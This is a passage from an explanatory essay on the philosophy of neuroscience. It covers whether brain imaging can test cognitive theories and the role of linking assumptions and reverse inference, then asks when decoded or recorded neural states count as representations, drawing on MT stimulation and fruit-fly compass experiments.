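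Page also argues that most psychological theories are too vague to predict brain activity, and that a theory detailed enough to do so would probably differ from its rivals in its behavioural predictions too, making imaging unnecessary. The second claim is doubtful. The prototype and exemplar models that Mack, Preston and Love compared were detailed enough to give a figure for every item, yet they fitted people's answers equally well. *Using fMRI to Constrain Theories of Cognition* (2013) recommends imaging for such cases, where different models make the same behavioural predictions.

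### Why nobody could meet the challenge as stated

Roskies objects that Coltheart rules out brain data by stipulation, and this objection also applies to the terms of his challenge. A purely psychological theory makes predictions only about stimuli, responses and mental functions. Neither A nor B can therefore predict a pattern of brain activity, so no study could satisfy Coltheart's conditions.

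Roskies therefore revises the challenge to allow statements that connect functions with brain structures. These statements can't be part of the psychological theories, but researchers can use them to derive predictions. She proposes a general one, S: if two tasks activate the same brain structures, that is evidence that they use the same functions, and if they activate different structures, that is evidence that they use different functions. S allows exceptions because it is only a claim about which conclusion the evidence favors.

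Given S, we should expect one network if a single system controls both kinds of attention, and two networks if two systems do. Umiltà's data then give some reason to prefer the two-system theory, which was all Coltheart asked for. Coltheart also accepted, for the sake of argument, that there is "some systematic mapping from psychological function to brain structure", and Roskies thinks S follows naturally from this.

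Coltheart (2013), in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, states explicitly that researchers must add proposals linking cognition to the brain before they can test a cognitive theory by imaging. By 2013, the disagreement was mostly about how strong those links had to be and whether anyone had good enough ones.

### How much evidence a link provides

Let E be the observation that two tasks activate different areas. E favours theory B over theory A, given S, when

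P(E | B and S) > P(E | A and S)

where P(E | B and S) is the probability of E if both B and S are true. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly E favours B.

In practice, researchers are never certain of S. Suppose that if S holds, E has a probability of 0.8 under B (two systems) and 0.2 under A (one system). If S doesn't hold, activity tells us nothing about functions, and E has a probability of 0.5 under either theory. A researcher with a credence of 0.6 in S, meaning that they think it 60% likely to be true, can work out:

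- P(E | B) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- P(E | A) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32

The likelihood ratio is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. A researcher who started out thinking A and B equally likely should now think B 68% likely. These numbers are invented, but they show how the strength of the evidence depends on confidence in the link:

| Credence in S | P(E given B) | P(E given A) | Likelihood ratio |
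| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |

(The calculation assumes that S is equally likely to be true whichever theory is right.)

Someone with no confidence in S should ignore the scan, as Coltheart's extreme position of 2004 recommended, but anyone with a little confidence in S should change their mind a little. Coltheart's reply to Jonides overlooks this middle ground. Although the theory of two memory systems could have survived either result, finding different areas supports it if that result was more likely on that theory than on its rival. Finding a single area would then have counted against the theory without refuting it.

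The formula also shows the error in what *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* calls the consistency fallacy. Researchers commit it when they claim that their data support a theory merely because the two are consistent, without showing that the experiment could have come out against the theory. They report that P(E | B) is high and never consider P(E | A). The fallacy seems to be common. *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013) describes a survey by Tressoldi and colleagues of fMRI studies published between 2007 and 2011. The survey found that only 11% of the studies aimed to test a theory of cognition, and that about half of those contained the fallacy.

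### Weak points in S

Roskies considers several ways S could fail. One is that a single area may perform several functions. A cubic millimetre of brain, roughly the smallest volume fMRI could distinguish when she wrote, contains around 100,000 nerve cells, enough to form different networks. Another is that several areas may perform the same function. For instance, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes seems to repeat the same processing for each part of the visual field.

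Each of these two failures weakens the evidence by changing a different probability. Suppose again that the probability of finding different areas is 0.8 if there are two cognitive systems and 0.2 if there is one. If functions often share an area, the first figure might fall to 0.4. If single functions are often spread over several areas, the second might rise to 0.5.

| | Likelihood ratio for two systems when the areas differ | Likelihood ratio for one system when the area is the same |
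| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 4 | 4 |
| Functions often share an area | 2 | 1.3 |
| One function often has several areas | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Inferring one system from one area is especially risky when functions share areas, and inferring two systems from two areas is riskier when a single function uses several areas.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the first risk with fMRI adaptation. People perform one task until the response in a brain area weakens, then switch to a second task. If the response stays weak, the two tasks probably use the same cells; if it recovers, they probably use different cells in the same area. This technique needs its own linking assumption, that cells whose response has weakened during one task will also respond weakly during another task that uses them.

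Roskies thinks the second risk is often small, given what we know about how brains evolved and specialised. When people practise a movement, for example, the networks that control it change, and she finds it unlikely that the old and new networks perform exactly the same computations. This seems reasonable for movement, but it is harder to know how often the same is true of reasoning or memory.

Page questions what counts as a different function. High and low tones activate different parts of the auditory cortex, which is laid out by pitch. According to S, this is evidence that people use different functions to detect them, although most psychologists would say detecting pitch is one function. The psychologist Richard Henson, who had defended a rule much like S in 2005, answered that detecting high tones and detecting low tones could count as two functions. Page replies that any two stimuli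 people can tell apart must produce some difference in the brain, so the number of functions would keep growing as scanners improved, until there was one for every such pair.

Cells A and E in Jeffress's row likewise do the same kind of job on different inputs, since they respond most to different time differences. To use S sensibly, researchers have to say in advance how finely they are dividing up functions, and they can decide that only with a psychological theory. Roskies accepts that functions come at many levels of detail, but thinks sceptics would need to show that fMRI is uninformative at every level that interests psychologists.

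The scanner adds further uncertainty. Page cites work from 2001 in which Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded from nerve cells and measured blood oxygen at the same time. The fMRI signal mostly reflected an area's input and internal processing, with its output contributing less. An area might therefore look active while the rest of the brain is suppressing its function. The electrical signal was also at least ten times clearer than the fMRI signal, so an area that looks quiet in a scan may have been responding to the task.

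More recent work has not shown that S is generally reliable. According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* (2019), fMRI has not consistently located particular cognitive processes across contexts. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* (2024) notes that working memory, spatial attention and language produce overlapping patterns of activity. Credence in S should therefore vary with the pair of functions, since S is much safer for seeing and hearing than for two kinds of reasoning.

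Some researchers avoid relying on particular brain locations. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* (2022) observes that cognitive theories rarely predict where activity will occur, but nearly always predict which tasks share processes and should therefore produce similar activity. Experts listed the mental processes involved in each of many tasks, and a model used these lists and some of the scans to predict the pattern of activity for tasks it had not seen. It predicted some patterns almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, and others less well. In principle, researchers could compare two theories that give different lists for the same tasks by testing which better predicts the scans.

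This partly answers Page's story about the spreadsheet. Correcting the columns would not change anyone's view of how people produce words if each stage still had its own area. But if the corrected version put two supposedly separate stages in the same area, we could reasonably wonder whether they were separate.

### Remembering and knowing

Henson had offered Coltheart a study of recognition memory, which he and his colleagues published in 1999. People saw a series of items and later took a test that mixed these with new ones. For each item they recognised, they said whether they remembered seeing it or just knew they had seen it, without recalling the occasion.

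Some psychologists explain these answers with two memory processes, recollection and familiarity. Others think there is only one scale of memory strength, and that people say "remember" when the strength is above a high threshold and "know" when it is between that and a lower one. Behavioural experiments had struggled to distinguish these theories. Henson and his colleagues scanned people during the test and compared two areas:

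| Answer | Left parietal area | Right prefrontal area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember | Most active | Least active |
| Know | Less active | Most active |
| New | Less active | In between |

Henson argued that two processes could explain this more easily than one. If activity in both areas simply followed memory strength, we would not expect "remember" to produce the most activity in one area and the least in the other.

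Coltheart found another explanation in Henson's own later work. Activity in the parietal area might track memory strength, while the prefrontal area might check decisions about items whose strength is close to the threshold for calling them old. Suppose the threshold is 4, and a typical remembered item has a strength of 9, a known item 5 and a new item 2. Their distances from the threshold are then 5, 1 and 2. Known items are closest, followed by new items and then remembered ones, which matches the order of prefrontal activity from highest to lowest. So one kind of memory plus a checking process would produce the pattern.

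Henson (2006) accepts that this fits the data but points out that it is a third theory, which adds a process to the original single-process one. He doesn't think any experiment, with or without a scanner, refutes a theory outright, and he thinks researchers should respond to a new theory with a new experiment. He cites later studies that took decision processes into account and still linked familiarity with the perirhinal cortex and recollection with other areas, including the hippocampus. He thinks these studies still favour two memory processes.

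Page objects that a single scale with two thresholds could also produce such results, if one area responds to any item above the lower threshold and another only to items above the higher one. He also points out that Wayne Donaldson, whom Henson counted as a single-process theorist, never denied that people sometimes recollect details. Donaldson denied only that the remember/know procedure separates recollection from familiarity. If Donaldson is right, finding recollection in the brain would not show that it influenced people's answers.

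The 1999 result probably met Coltheart's challenge in the weak sense he set, because it was more likely on the two-process theory than on the single-process theory as it then stood. But its strength as evidence depended partly on a specific link between the prefrontal area and familiarity. When Henson's group came to think the area was involved in checking instead, the same data became much weaker evidence. This can happen even if S is true, because S doesn't specify which function an area performs.

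### A face and a house in the same place

An experiment by Kathleen O'Craven, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher, also from 1999, had better links between measurement and computation. They tested whether attention selects locations (like a spotlight), features such as movement, or whole objects.

Mather and colleagues, including Kanwisher, describe an experiment in which each stimulus was a transparent face on top of a house, so that both were in the same place, and one of them moved. Participants had to watch for repeated faces, for repeated houses, or for the direction of movement. Earlier research had identified one brain area that responds selectively to faces, another that responds to houses and other scenes, and a third that responds to motion.

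Suppose the house is moving and the participant is attending only to the direction of movement. The theories then lead to different expectations about the other two areas:

| What attention selects | Expected activity |
| --- | --- |
| A location | The face and house areas both benefit, since the face and house are in the same place |
| A feature | Neither benefits, since the participant is attending only to movement |
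| An object | The house area benefits more than the face area, since the house is what is moving |

The results supported the third theory. When people attended to one attribute of an object, activity also increased in the area for its other attribute, compared with the attributes of the other object. So people who attended to a house's movement seemed to process the house as well, though the task did not require it.

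None of the three theories includes any claim about the brain. The links to brain areas came from earlier experiments on what makes each area respond, which did not depend on any theory of attention. The test would have worked as well if the face area had been at the other end of the brain, as long as the researchers knew where it was. Page's misaligned columns would have mattered a great deal here, because swapping the face and house areas would have reversed the conclusion.

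A defender of feature-based attention could reply that attention selects the movement first and then spreads to the house. fMRI is too slow to rule this out, since the stages of thought usually take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But this reply changes the theory, because attention would now spread to the rest of the object but not to another object in the same place.

### Inferring a mental process from an active area

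O'Craven and colleagues inferred from activity in the house area that people were processing the house. Working backwards from an active brain area to a mental process is called *reverse inference*, and it is often much less secure than in their experiment. In his talk slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a claim from the 2008 American presidential campaign that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. The evidence was activity in the insula, an area "associated with negative emotions". This would be good evidence only if the insula were rarely active for other reasons.

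Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), measured how much such an inference can add. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, to compare how often Broca's area was active in studies of language and in other studies. Broca's area is on the left side of the front of the brain, and doctors have linked it with speech since the nineteenth century. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

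P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

If someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that a task involves language, learning that Broca's area was active raises that probability to only about 0.69. This increase implies that activity was a little more than twice as likely in the language studies as in the others. Someone who started at 0.1 would reach only about 0.2.

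In a later discussion of this analysis, Poldrack emphasises the base rate, meaning how often an area is active across all kinds of task. Activity in an area is strong evidence for a process if only that process activates it, but very weak evidence if the area is active during almost everything. Mather and colleagues agree, but argue that a few areas, including the face and house areas, respond selectively enough to support solid reverse inferences.

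A database also can't be more accurate than its labels. If people silently talk to themselves during an arithmetic task, the task may involve language even though the database labels it only as arithmetic. This would make Broca's area look less selective for language than it is.

The philosopher Edouard Machery defended the practice in *In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014). He argued that researchers should use it to compare two specific hypotheses, by asking which makes the observed activity more probable. They don't need to decide how likely either hypothesis was beforehand, or show that a brain area has only one function.

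Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an area is active in 40% of studies of language, 40% of studies of musical rhythm and 2% of studies of face recognition. Activity there doesn't help distinguish language from rhythm, but it favours language over face recognition by 20 to 1. An average over all non-language tasks would hide both facts. So Poldrack's modest figure for Broca's area doesn't show that every inference from that area is weak.

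Machery's approach works well when a dispute is between two known alternatives, as it was in the face and house experiment. It is less helpful if the true explanation is a third process that nobody has considered, as the checking process was in the early discussion of Henson's memory study. The approach doesn't require prior probabilities, but researchers still need to know how likely the activity is under each hypothesis, and they often have to estimate this from a few earlier studies.

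According to Mather and colleagues, Coltheart thought that imaging could inform cognitive theories only if a process occurred in just one brain area and that area did nothing else. Reverse inference, from activity in the area to the process, would then be certain. But evidence can be useful without providing certainty, and psychologists don't expect certainty from behavioural evidence.

### Holding behaviour and brain damage to the same standard

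Response times also need a linking assumption, which is that a change in response time reflects a change in some aspect of cognitive operations. *Control over the strength of connections between modules* (2015) states this assumption and argues that researchers can use changes in brain activity in the same way. Studies of brain damage need what psychologists call the transparency assumption, which is that an injured person's mind is the normal system with something missing or impaired. This would be false if the person had found a new way of doing the task or the brain had rewired itself.

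Coltheart had given two examples of evidence that he thought did distinguish between psychological theories, and Henson shows that both depend on such assumptions. The first concerns whether readers convert print into speech all at once or partly from left to right. The time people take to read an irregular word aloud depends on how far along the word the irregularity comes, which Coltheart took to show that they work from left to right. But Marco Zorzi had built a network in 2000 that processed all the letters at once and reproduced the effect. In his model, the effect depended on how consistently letters correspond to sounds, which tends to vary with their position in a word. Henson adds that some other left-to-right effects might arise when people prepare to speak, after they have converted the print. He doesn't conclude that reading is parallel, and he reports that Coltheart sent him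 further evidence against that view.

The second example was whether people need to know what an irregular word means to read it aloud. Coltheart cited four patients who had lost much of their knowledge of meanings but could still read irregular words normally. Henson's colleagues studied 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys such knowledge. The patients who had lost more of it were generally worse at reading irregular words. Three of the 48 read them normally at first, as Coltheart's four did, but got worse as the disease progressed.

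Henson thinks this favours the view that meaning helps. But the disease might also spread to nearby tissue that has a separate role in reading, which would make both abilities decline together even if neither depended on the other. Whether the 48 patients are better evidence than Coltheart's four depends partly on how likely such spread is.

Page would resist treating all these methods alike. He says that psychological theories are supposed to explain behaviour, so they make predictions about it in a way that they don't about blood oxygen. This is true of some behaviour. A theory of reading should predict how people pronounce "yacht", which researchers can check with little more than a tape recorder. But a theory predicts response times only if it also specifies how long each step takes, which is why Anderson and Pylyshyn could disagree about what the times showed. Page accepts that psychologists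 have long used pupil size and sweating as evidence, and says that the value of this evidence depends on how well researchers can connect it with mental functions. The same condition should apply to fMRI, which will often meet it less well than response times do, because researchers have to link mental function to nerve cells and then nerve cells to blood oxygen.

Mather and colleagues also compare the results of the two approaches, citing Anthony Greenwald's review of 13 prominent controversies in cognitive and social psychology. Only one had been clearly resolved, and brain research had resolved it. The studies they cite for that case are about mental rotation, and Pylyshyn didn't think brain imaging could settle the wider dispute about mental images. Even so, the 12 unresolved controversies suggest that behavioural evidence often leaves room for reinterpretation too.

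Henson worries most about an assumption behind all three kinds of evidence. Psychologists usually assume that the mind has components which an experiment or an injury can affect one at a time. Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap argued in 1997 that every component of the brain influences every other, so a change meant for one spreads to all of them. Henson replies that the parts of a living cell are just as interconnected, yet biologists began to understand cells by isolating those parts. He thinks the best test of the assumption is whether research that relies on it leads to successful theories, but he admits that he finds the assumption hard to reconcile with what is known about the brain.

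## Recording a state and showing that the system uses it

Researchers may find a reliable link between activity in part of a brain and something in the world without knowing whether the brain uses that activity. Three findings are easy to confuse: a state varies with something in the world, an observer can decode that thing (predict it from a recording of the state), and the system uses the state to stand for that thing. Only the third makes the state a representation, and neither of the first two guarantees the third.

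### A warm processor

A state can vary with something even if an observer can't decode that thing from the state. For example, changing one letter of a message changes its encrypted version, but someone without the key can't recover the message from the encrypted version.

An observer can also decode something that the system never uses. A computer's processor gets warmer when it works harder, so an engineer with a thermometer can tell whether it is busy. If no program or circuit responds to the temperature, the computer isn't using it to represent anything.

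Many processors contain a temperature sensor and slow down when they overheat, so the temperature affects what the machine does. But a processor would slow down just as much if the sun had heated it. The machine uses the sensor's reading as a measure of heat, even though an engineer could use the same reading to infer the workload.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give measures that help to separate these findings. They are based on entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing a state r reduces uncertainty about a feature s. If n is some other feature, then:

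- Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes
- Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in r that s explains
- Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), which is 1 if n makes no difference to r once s is fixed

Suppose a processor is equally likely to be idle or busy, in a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm:

| Workload | Room | Processor temperature |
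| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | Cold | 40 °C |
| Idle | Warm | 50 °C |
| Busy | Cold | 70 °C |
| Busy | Warm | 80 °C |

The temperature always reveals the workload, so its sensitivity to workload is 1. The four temperatures are equally likely, so H(r) is 2 bits. The workload accounts for only one of those bits, so the specificity is 0.5. The room explains all the remaining variation, so the invariance is 0. Air conditioning would raise the specificity by removing the variation due to the room, but the processor still wouldn't use its temperature. Pohl and colleagues therefore add a fourth dimension, functionality, which is whether later processes use the information. They argue that researchers have to assess functionality causally, because use implies causation.

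### The decoder's dictum

Much of the debate about decoding is over brain scans. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures a signal from each. Suppose two voxels give readings of 5 and 3 when someone looks at vertical stripes, and 4 and 4 when they look at horizontal ones. The average is 4 in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at averages will find no difference. But subtracting the second reading from the first gives 2 for vertical stripes and 0 for horizontal ones, so the researcher can decode the stripes by classifying them as vertical whenever the difference is above 1.

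This rule is a linear classifier. It multiplies each reading by a weight (here 1 and −1), adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In practice, a computer uses some of the scans to find weights for hundreds of voxels, and researchers test those weights on the remaining scans.

In *Decoding the Brain* (2017), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They think the dictum is appealing because linear classifiers resemble nerve cells. Both combine many inputs and give some more weight than others, so if a linear classifier can extract some information in one step, a cell that received the same pattern presumably could too. Researchers already distrust more powerful classifiers, which might extract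 information that no cell could.

Their objection is that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any difference that helps it tell two conditions apart, whether or not the brain uses it. This happens even where neuroscientists know what an area represents. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, cells that respond most strongly to the same orientation are grouped in columns. Researchers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, even though a typical voxel is too large to isolate a single column. The classifier might be exploiting an accident of how the voxels sample the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. If it uses the edges, it can decode orientation without detecting the brain's code for it.

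Decoding can also succeed with the wrong format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that stored numbers in binary. The researchers could still decode the numbers using features of their decimal digits, because binary and decimal numerals correspond systematically. Someone who decoded the contents of Block's binary multiplier in this way might wrongly conclude that it worked in decimal.

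Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell from brain scans whether people were looking at living or non-living things. A colleague later finds the scans and the pictures but not the labels, notices that some of the pictures show small things and others large ones, and trains a second classifier to tell those apart. It works just as well, because all the small things happened to be living. Gessell and colleagues accept that a further experiment with elephants and teaspoons could separate the two categories, but reply that some other category might always fit the new pictures too. They are right, but the same is true of evidence in other sciences, and it matters in practice only when the brain might plausibly be representing another category.

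### Can better decoding rescue the dictum?

One reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that the dictum holds for whichever area gives the best decoding. They answer that, in the case of motion, this rule would have picked out the less specialised area. Most cells in the middle temporal area (MT) respond selectively to the direction of motion, compared with less than half of the cells in V1. But in a 2009 fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from the human counterpart of MT.

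Poor decoding is also an unreliable sign that an area doesn't represent something. Julien Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single cells in areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. In the areas furthest forward, the cells clearly distinguished one individual's face from another's, but a classifier could not decode the faces' identities from the scans.

Another reply is that decoding becomes strong evidence once it predicts behaviour. Mark Williams and colleagues scanned people's brains while they sorted shapes into categories. The researchers could decode the category from two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital complex, decoding worked only on trials where the person answered correctly. In an earlier part of the system, it worked whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral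 occipital complex.

Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but think it is too weak. An area can contain information that the brain has to convert into another format before using it, and the unconverted information may also predict behaviour. They recommend using a psychological model to connect the arrangement of activity patterns with behaviour. People usually answer faster when a stimulus is clearly on one side of a boundary between categories. In the stripes example, a difference of 3 is further from the threshold of 1 than a difference of 1.2, so people should respond to it faster. Two studies, one using fMRI and one using magnetic recordings, found this relationship between distance and response time.

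This is an improvement, because a difference that only the classifier could exploit would be unlikely to predict how long people take to answer. But an area that merely received a copy of the signal that people based their answers on could show the same relationship. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that their remedy is enough to establish what an area represents.

Decoding alone can be evidence of representation, but not strong evidence. A state that represents something accurately must carry information about it, so finding that information makes representation somewhat more likely. The evidence is weaker the more often researchers can decode information that the brain doesn't use, and the examples from V1 suggest that this happens fairly often.

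### Use and error

Most philosophers think that a representation must be something a system can use and that can be wrong. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but if a drought left one ring too faint to see, the mistake would be made by a person who counted the rings and gave the wrong age, not by the tree.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to explain both conditions. He starts with task functions, his term for the outcomes a system is supposed to bring about. The system must produce such an outcome robustly, meaning in varied circumstances, and its history must explain why it does so. For example, the outcome may have helped the system's ancestors survive, or the system may have learned to produce it through reward.

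On Shea's account, an internal state represents a condition if it has a useful relation to that condition and the relation explains how the system performs its task. The relation is often a correlation, but it can also be a match in structure, as when distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. The explanation has to be in terms of the steps of the system's algorithm. The warmth of a processor without a temperature sensor fails this test because it plays no part in any step.

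Shea's account also allows for error. Suppose a brain cell helps an animal to recognise faces, and one day it fires at a house. On this account, the cell represents faces because its correlation with faces explains the animal's success at recognising other animals, so firing at the house was an error. If the cell instead represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "a face or that house", and its firing could never be an error.

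Many philosophers dispute the role of history in accounts like this. Shea's account implies that if an exact copy of an adult monkey came into existence by chance, it would have no representations at first, even though it would behave just like the original. It would soon acquire some by acting and learning. Followers of Robert Cummins define a part's function by what it currently contributes to the rest of the system, so they can say that the copy has representations from the start. Their account is easier to apply to a device of unknown origin, but it makes it harder to say when a part is malfunctioning, because whatever a part currently does can look like its function.

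Frances Egan doubts that content (what a state represents) belongs in the scientific theory. She sees it as a gloss that helps people connect the theory with what they want explained. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies object that neuroscientists need to assign content before they can pick out the relevant signals. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan grants that researchers have to look for activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus. But researchers can use a correlation to find a signal without deciding that the signal is *about* the thing it correlates with, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

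Philosophers also disagree about what would justify talk of representations. Hochstein's *When Naturalisms Collide* contrasts those who think that successful scientific theories are justification enough with those who want an account of how physical processes could have content. He argues that each project needs the other. A minority, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, think that no satisfactory physical account exists and that much of cognition needs no representations.

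Scientists seem unsure how to apply the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Nearly all of them thought that cognition involves representations. But when the survey described a brain area that responded to faces, the scientists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that its activity represented faces. Information about the area's place in a wider network for recognising faces made no detectable difference. When the area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house.

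These answers don't show that use is irrelevant. A diagram of a network is weak evidence that other areas use a signal, and the survey had no question about an experiment that changed the signal.

### What intervention adds

Researchers can get some evidence of use without altering the system. In 1998, David Bradley and colleagues showed monkeys a picture of a transparent rotating cylinder that seems to turn first one way and then the other. Activity in MT predicted which direction the monkeys would report. The picture itself favours neither direction, so the cells were not just registering something in it that also caused the report.

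But the report might have had some other cause that also affected MT. Activity related to a choice can travel back to earlier areas. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Wilming and colleagues in which this happened in the human visual system. A recording from one of those areas could help predict a decision that had already begun elsewhere.

An *intervention* changes an internal state to see what changes downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that distinguishes intervention from observation. P(b | r) is the probability of behaviour b when researchers observe state r, and P(b | do(r)) is its probability when they bring r about. For the processor without a temperature sensor, P(busy | hot) is high. Warming the chip with a hairdryer gives it no extra work, so P(busy | do(hot)) is no higher than P(busy).

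Even a large effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a state represents. If the hairdryer makes the processor hot enough, it will make mistakes, but that doesn't mean its temperature stands for numbers. The change in behaviour has to fit what the state supposedly represents. If register N in the repeated-addition machine stands for the additions still to do, then adding 1 to N while the machine is multiplying 13 by 12 should raise the answer by exactly 13, to 169.

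This reasoning assumes that the intervention affects behaviour only through the state it is meant to change. It also assumes that the rest of the system responds to the altered state as it would if the state had arisen normally. Researchers can partly test these assumptions, but the reasoning still depends on them.

### Changing what a monkey reports

In an influential 1990 intervention, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated a group of MT cells that mostly preferred the same direction. They could do this because earlier recordings had shown that MT cells with similar preferred directions are close together.

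The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random. The experimenters could make the task harder by reducing the share that moved together. In each experiment, they placed an electrode among cells that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion, such as upward, and showed the dots in the part of the visual field to which those cells responded. The monkey then made an eye movement to indicate whether the dots were moving in that direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

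The current made the monkeys more likely to choose the stimulated cells' preferred direction. In 1992, the group and Chieko Murasugi published a larger set of 139 experiments. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them, and in 86 of those it shifted the monkeys' choices towards the preferred direction.

The direction of the shift shows that the monkeys' decisions depended on these cells' activity as a sign of which way the dots were moving. The current made the monkeys more accurate when the dots were moving in the cells' preferred direction and less accurate when they weren't, much as if the experimenters had added more dots moving that way. If it had merely distracted the monkeys, it should have made them less accurate whichever way the dots were moving. Behavioural experiments had shown that monkeys can judge motion, and recordings had shown that MT cells respond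 to it, but neither had shown that the judgements depend on the cells.

The experiment left open how the brain combines signals from cells that prefer different directions. Salzman and Newsome investigated this in 1994 by letting monkeys choose among eight directions. Suppose the dots move to the right while the current stimulates cells that prefer upward motion. If the brain averages the two signals and they are equally strong, the monkey should choose the diagonal between them. If the brain picks the stronger signal, the monkey should choose either right or up. The monkeys tended to choose one of the two directions, which favours an algorithm that picks the strongest signal.

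In 2002, however, James Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction, and the reports often fell between the direction the monkey saw and the one signaled through the electrode. The brain may therefore combine the same signals differently depending on the task. Without the electrode, it would have been hard to give the brain two conflicting signals while the monkey saw only one direction of motion.

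### The fly's compass

Many insects can keep to a course, and some find their way home after travelling far from the nest. They could do some of this by simple means, such as keeping a landmark in the same part of the eye. They could also keep an internal record of their heading, the direction they are facing, and update it whenever they turn.

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found such a record in the fruit fly. They held each fly's head still while it walked on a ball surrounded by a virtual scene, and used a microscope to watch activity in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the brain. One patch of activity, usually called a bump, moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump followed landmarks when they were visible and the fly's own movements in the dark. If the fly stood still in the dark, the bump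 stayed in place.

The bump's position stands for an angle, so the fly doesn't need a separate cell for each combination of heading and scene. The ring position for a given direction differed from fly to fly, so the researchers had to compare a new fly's bump with its heading for a while before they could read the heading from the bump.

In 2017, two groups explained how turning moves the bump. *A neuronal circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues) described cells that shift it clockwise and others that shift it counterclockwise. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a similar loop, in which signals about how fast the fly is turning push the bump around the ring.

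We can divide the ring into eight sectors of 45 degrees. When the bump is in sector 3, the compass cells there excite two sets of shifting cells, one that signals to sector 2 and one that signals to sector 4. If the fly isn't turning, the two sets balance. If it turns one way, the set that signals to sector 4 becomes more active and the bump moves there. A further turn at the same speed moves it to sector 5. The circuit therefore adds up turning speed over time to get an angle, which is called integration. Green and colleagues found that stimulating the shifting cells moved the bump predictably, and that the fly's compass needed these cells to keep track of its heading in the dark.

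Also in 2017, Sung Soo Kim, Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues moved the bump directly. They made the compass cells sensitive to light and shone a laser on one part of the ring while a tethered fly beat its wings. A new bump appeared there and the old one vanished. After they turned the laser off, the new bump persisted and moved around the ring much as a natural one does.

This was evidence about the algorithm. If each cell independently detected whether the fly was facing that cell's preferred direction, the old bump should have survived, because the fly had not turned. The result instead fits a ring attractor, a network in which nearby cells excite each other while the network as a whole suppresses activity elsewhere, so only one bump can last. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* explains how such a network can track an angle without vision. Theorists had proposed ring attractors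 for mammals' heading systems in the 1990s, but it is hard to see how behaviour alone could have shown that a fly had one.

Moving the bump still didn't show that flies steer by it. In 2019, Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues tested this by using a chemical method to rotate the bump in flies that were walking in a steady direction. If flies steer by the bump, they should then turn in the direction that returns it to its earlier position, even though this takes them off course, and they did. On an account like Shea's, the rotated bump misrepresented the fly's heading, and the fly acted on the error.

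Later research has followed the signal to other parts of the circuit. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* (2023) studies cells that receive copies of the bump and seem to use them to calculate with vectors, quantities with both a direction and a length.

*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether flies also use the compass to follow a smell. Biologists had mostly explained smell-following as a reflex, in which an insect heads upwind when it smells food and zigzags across the wind when it loses the scent. In the experiments, flies walked on a ball in the dark while a nozzle blew air at them from a consistent direction. The air smelled of cider vinegar whenever a fly was inside an invisible corridor. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving and returning,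 sometimes after wandering hundreds of millimetres away.

The flies' return paths were more direct than those in simulations that shuffled the flies' own runs and turns. When the researchers removed a slanting corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the smell and did not search around the place where it had last smelled vinegar. This behaviour suggests that the flies remembered a direction but not a location, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

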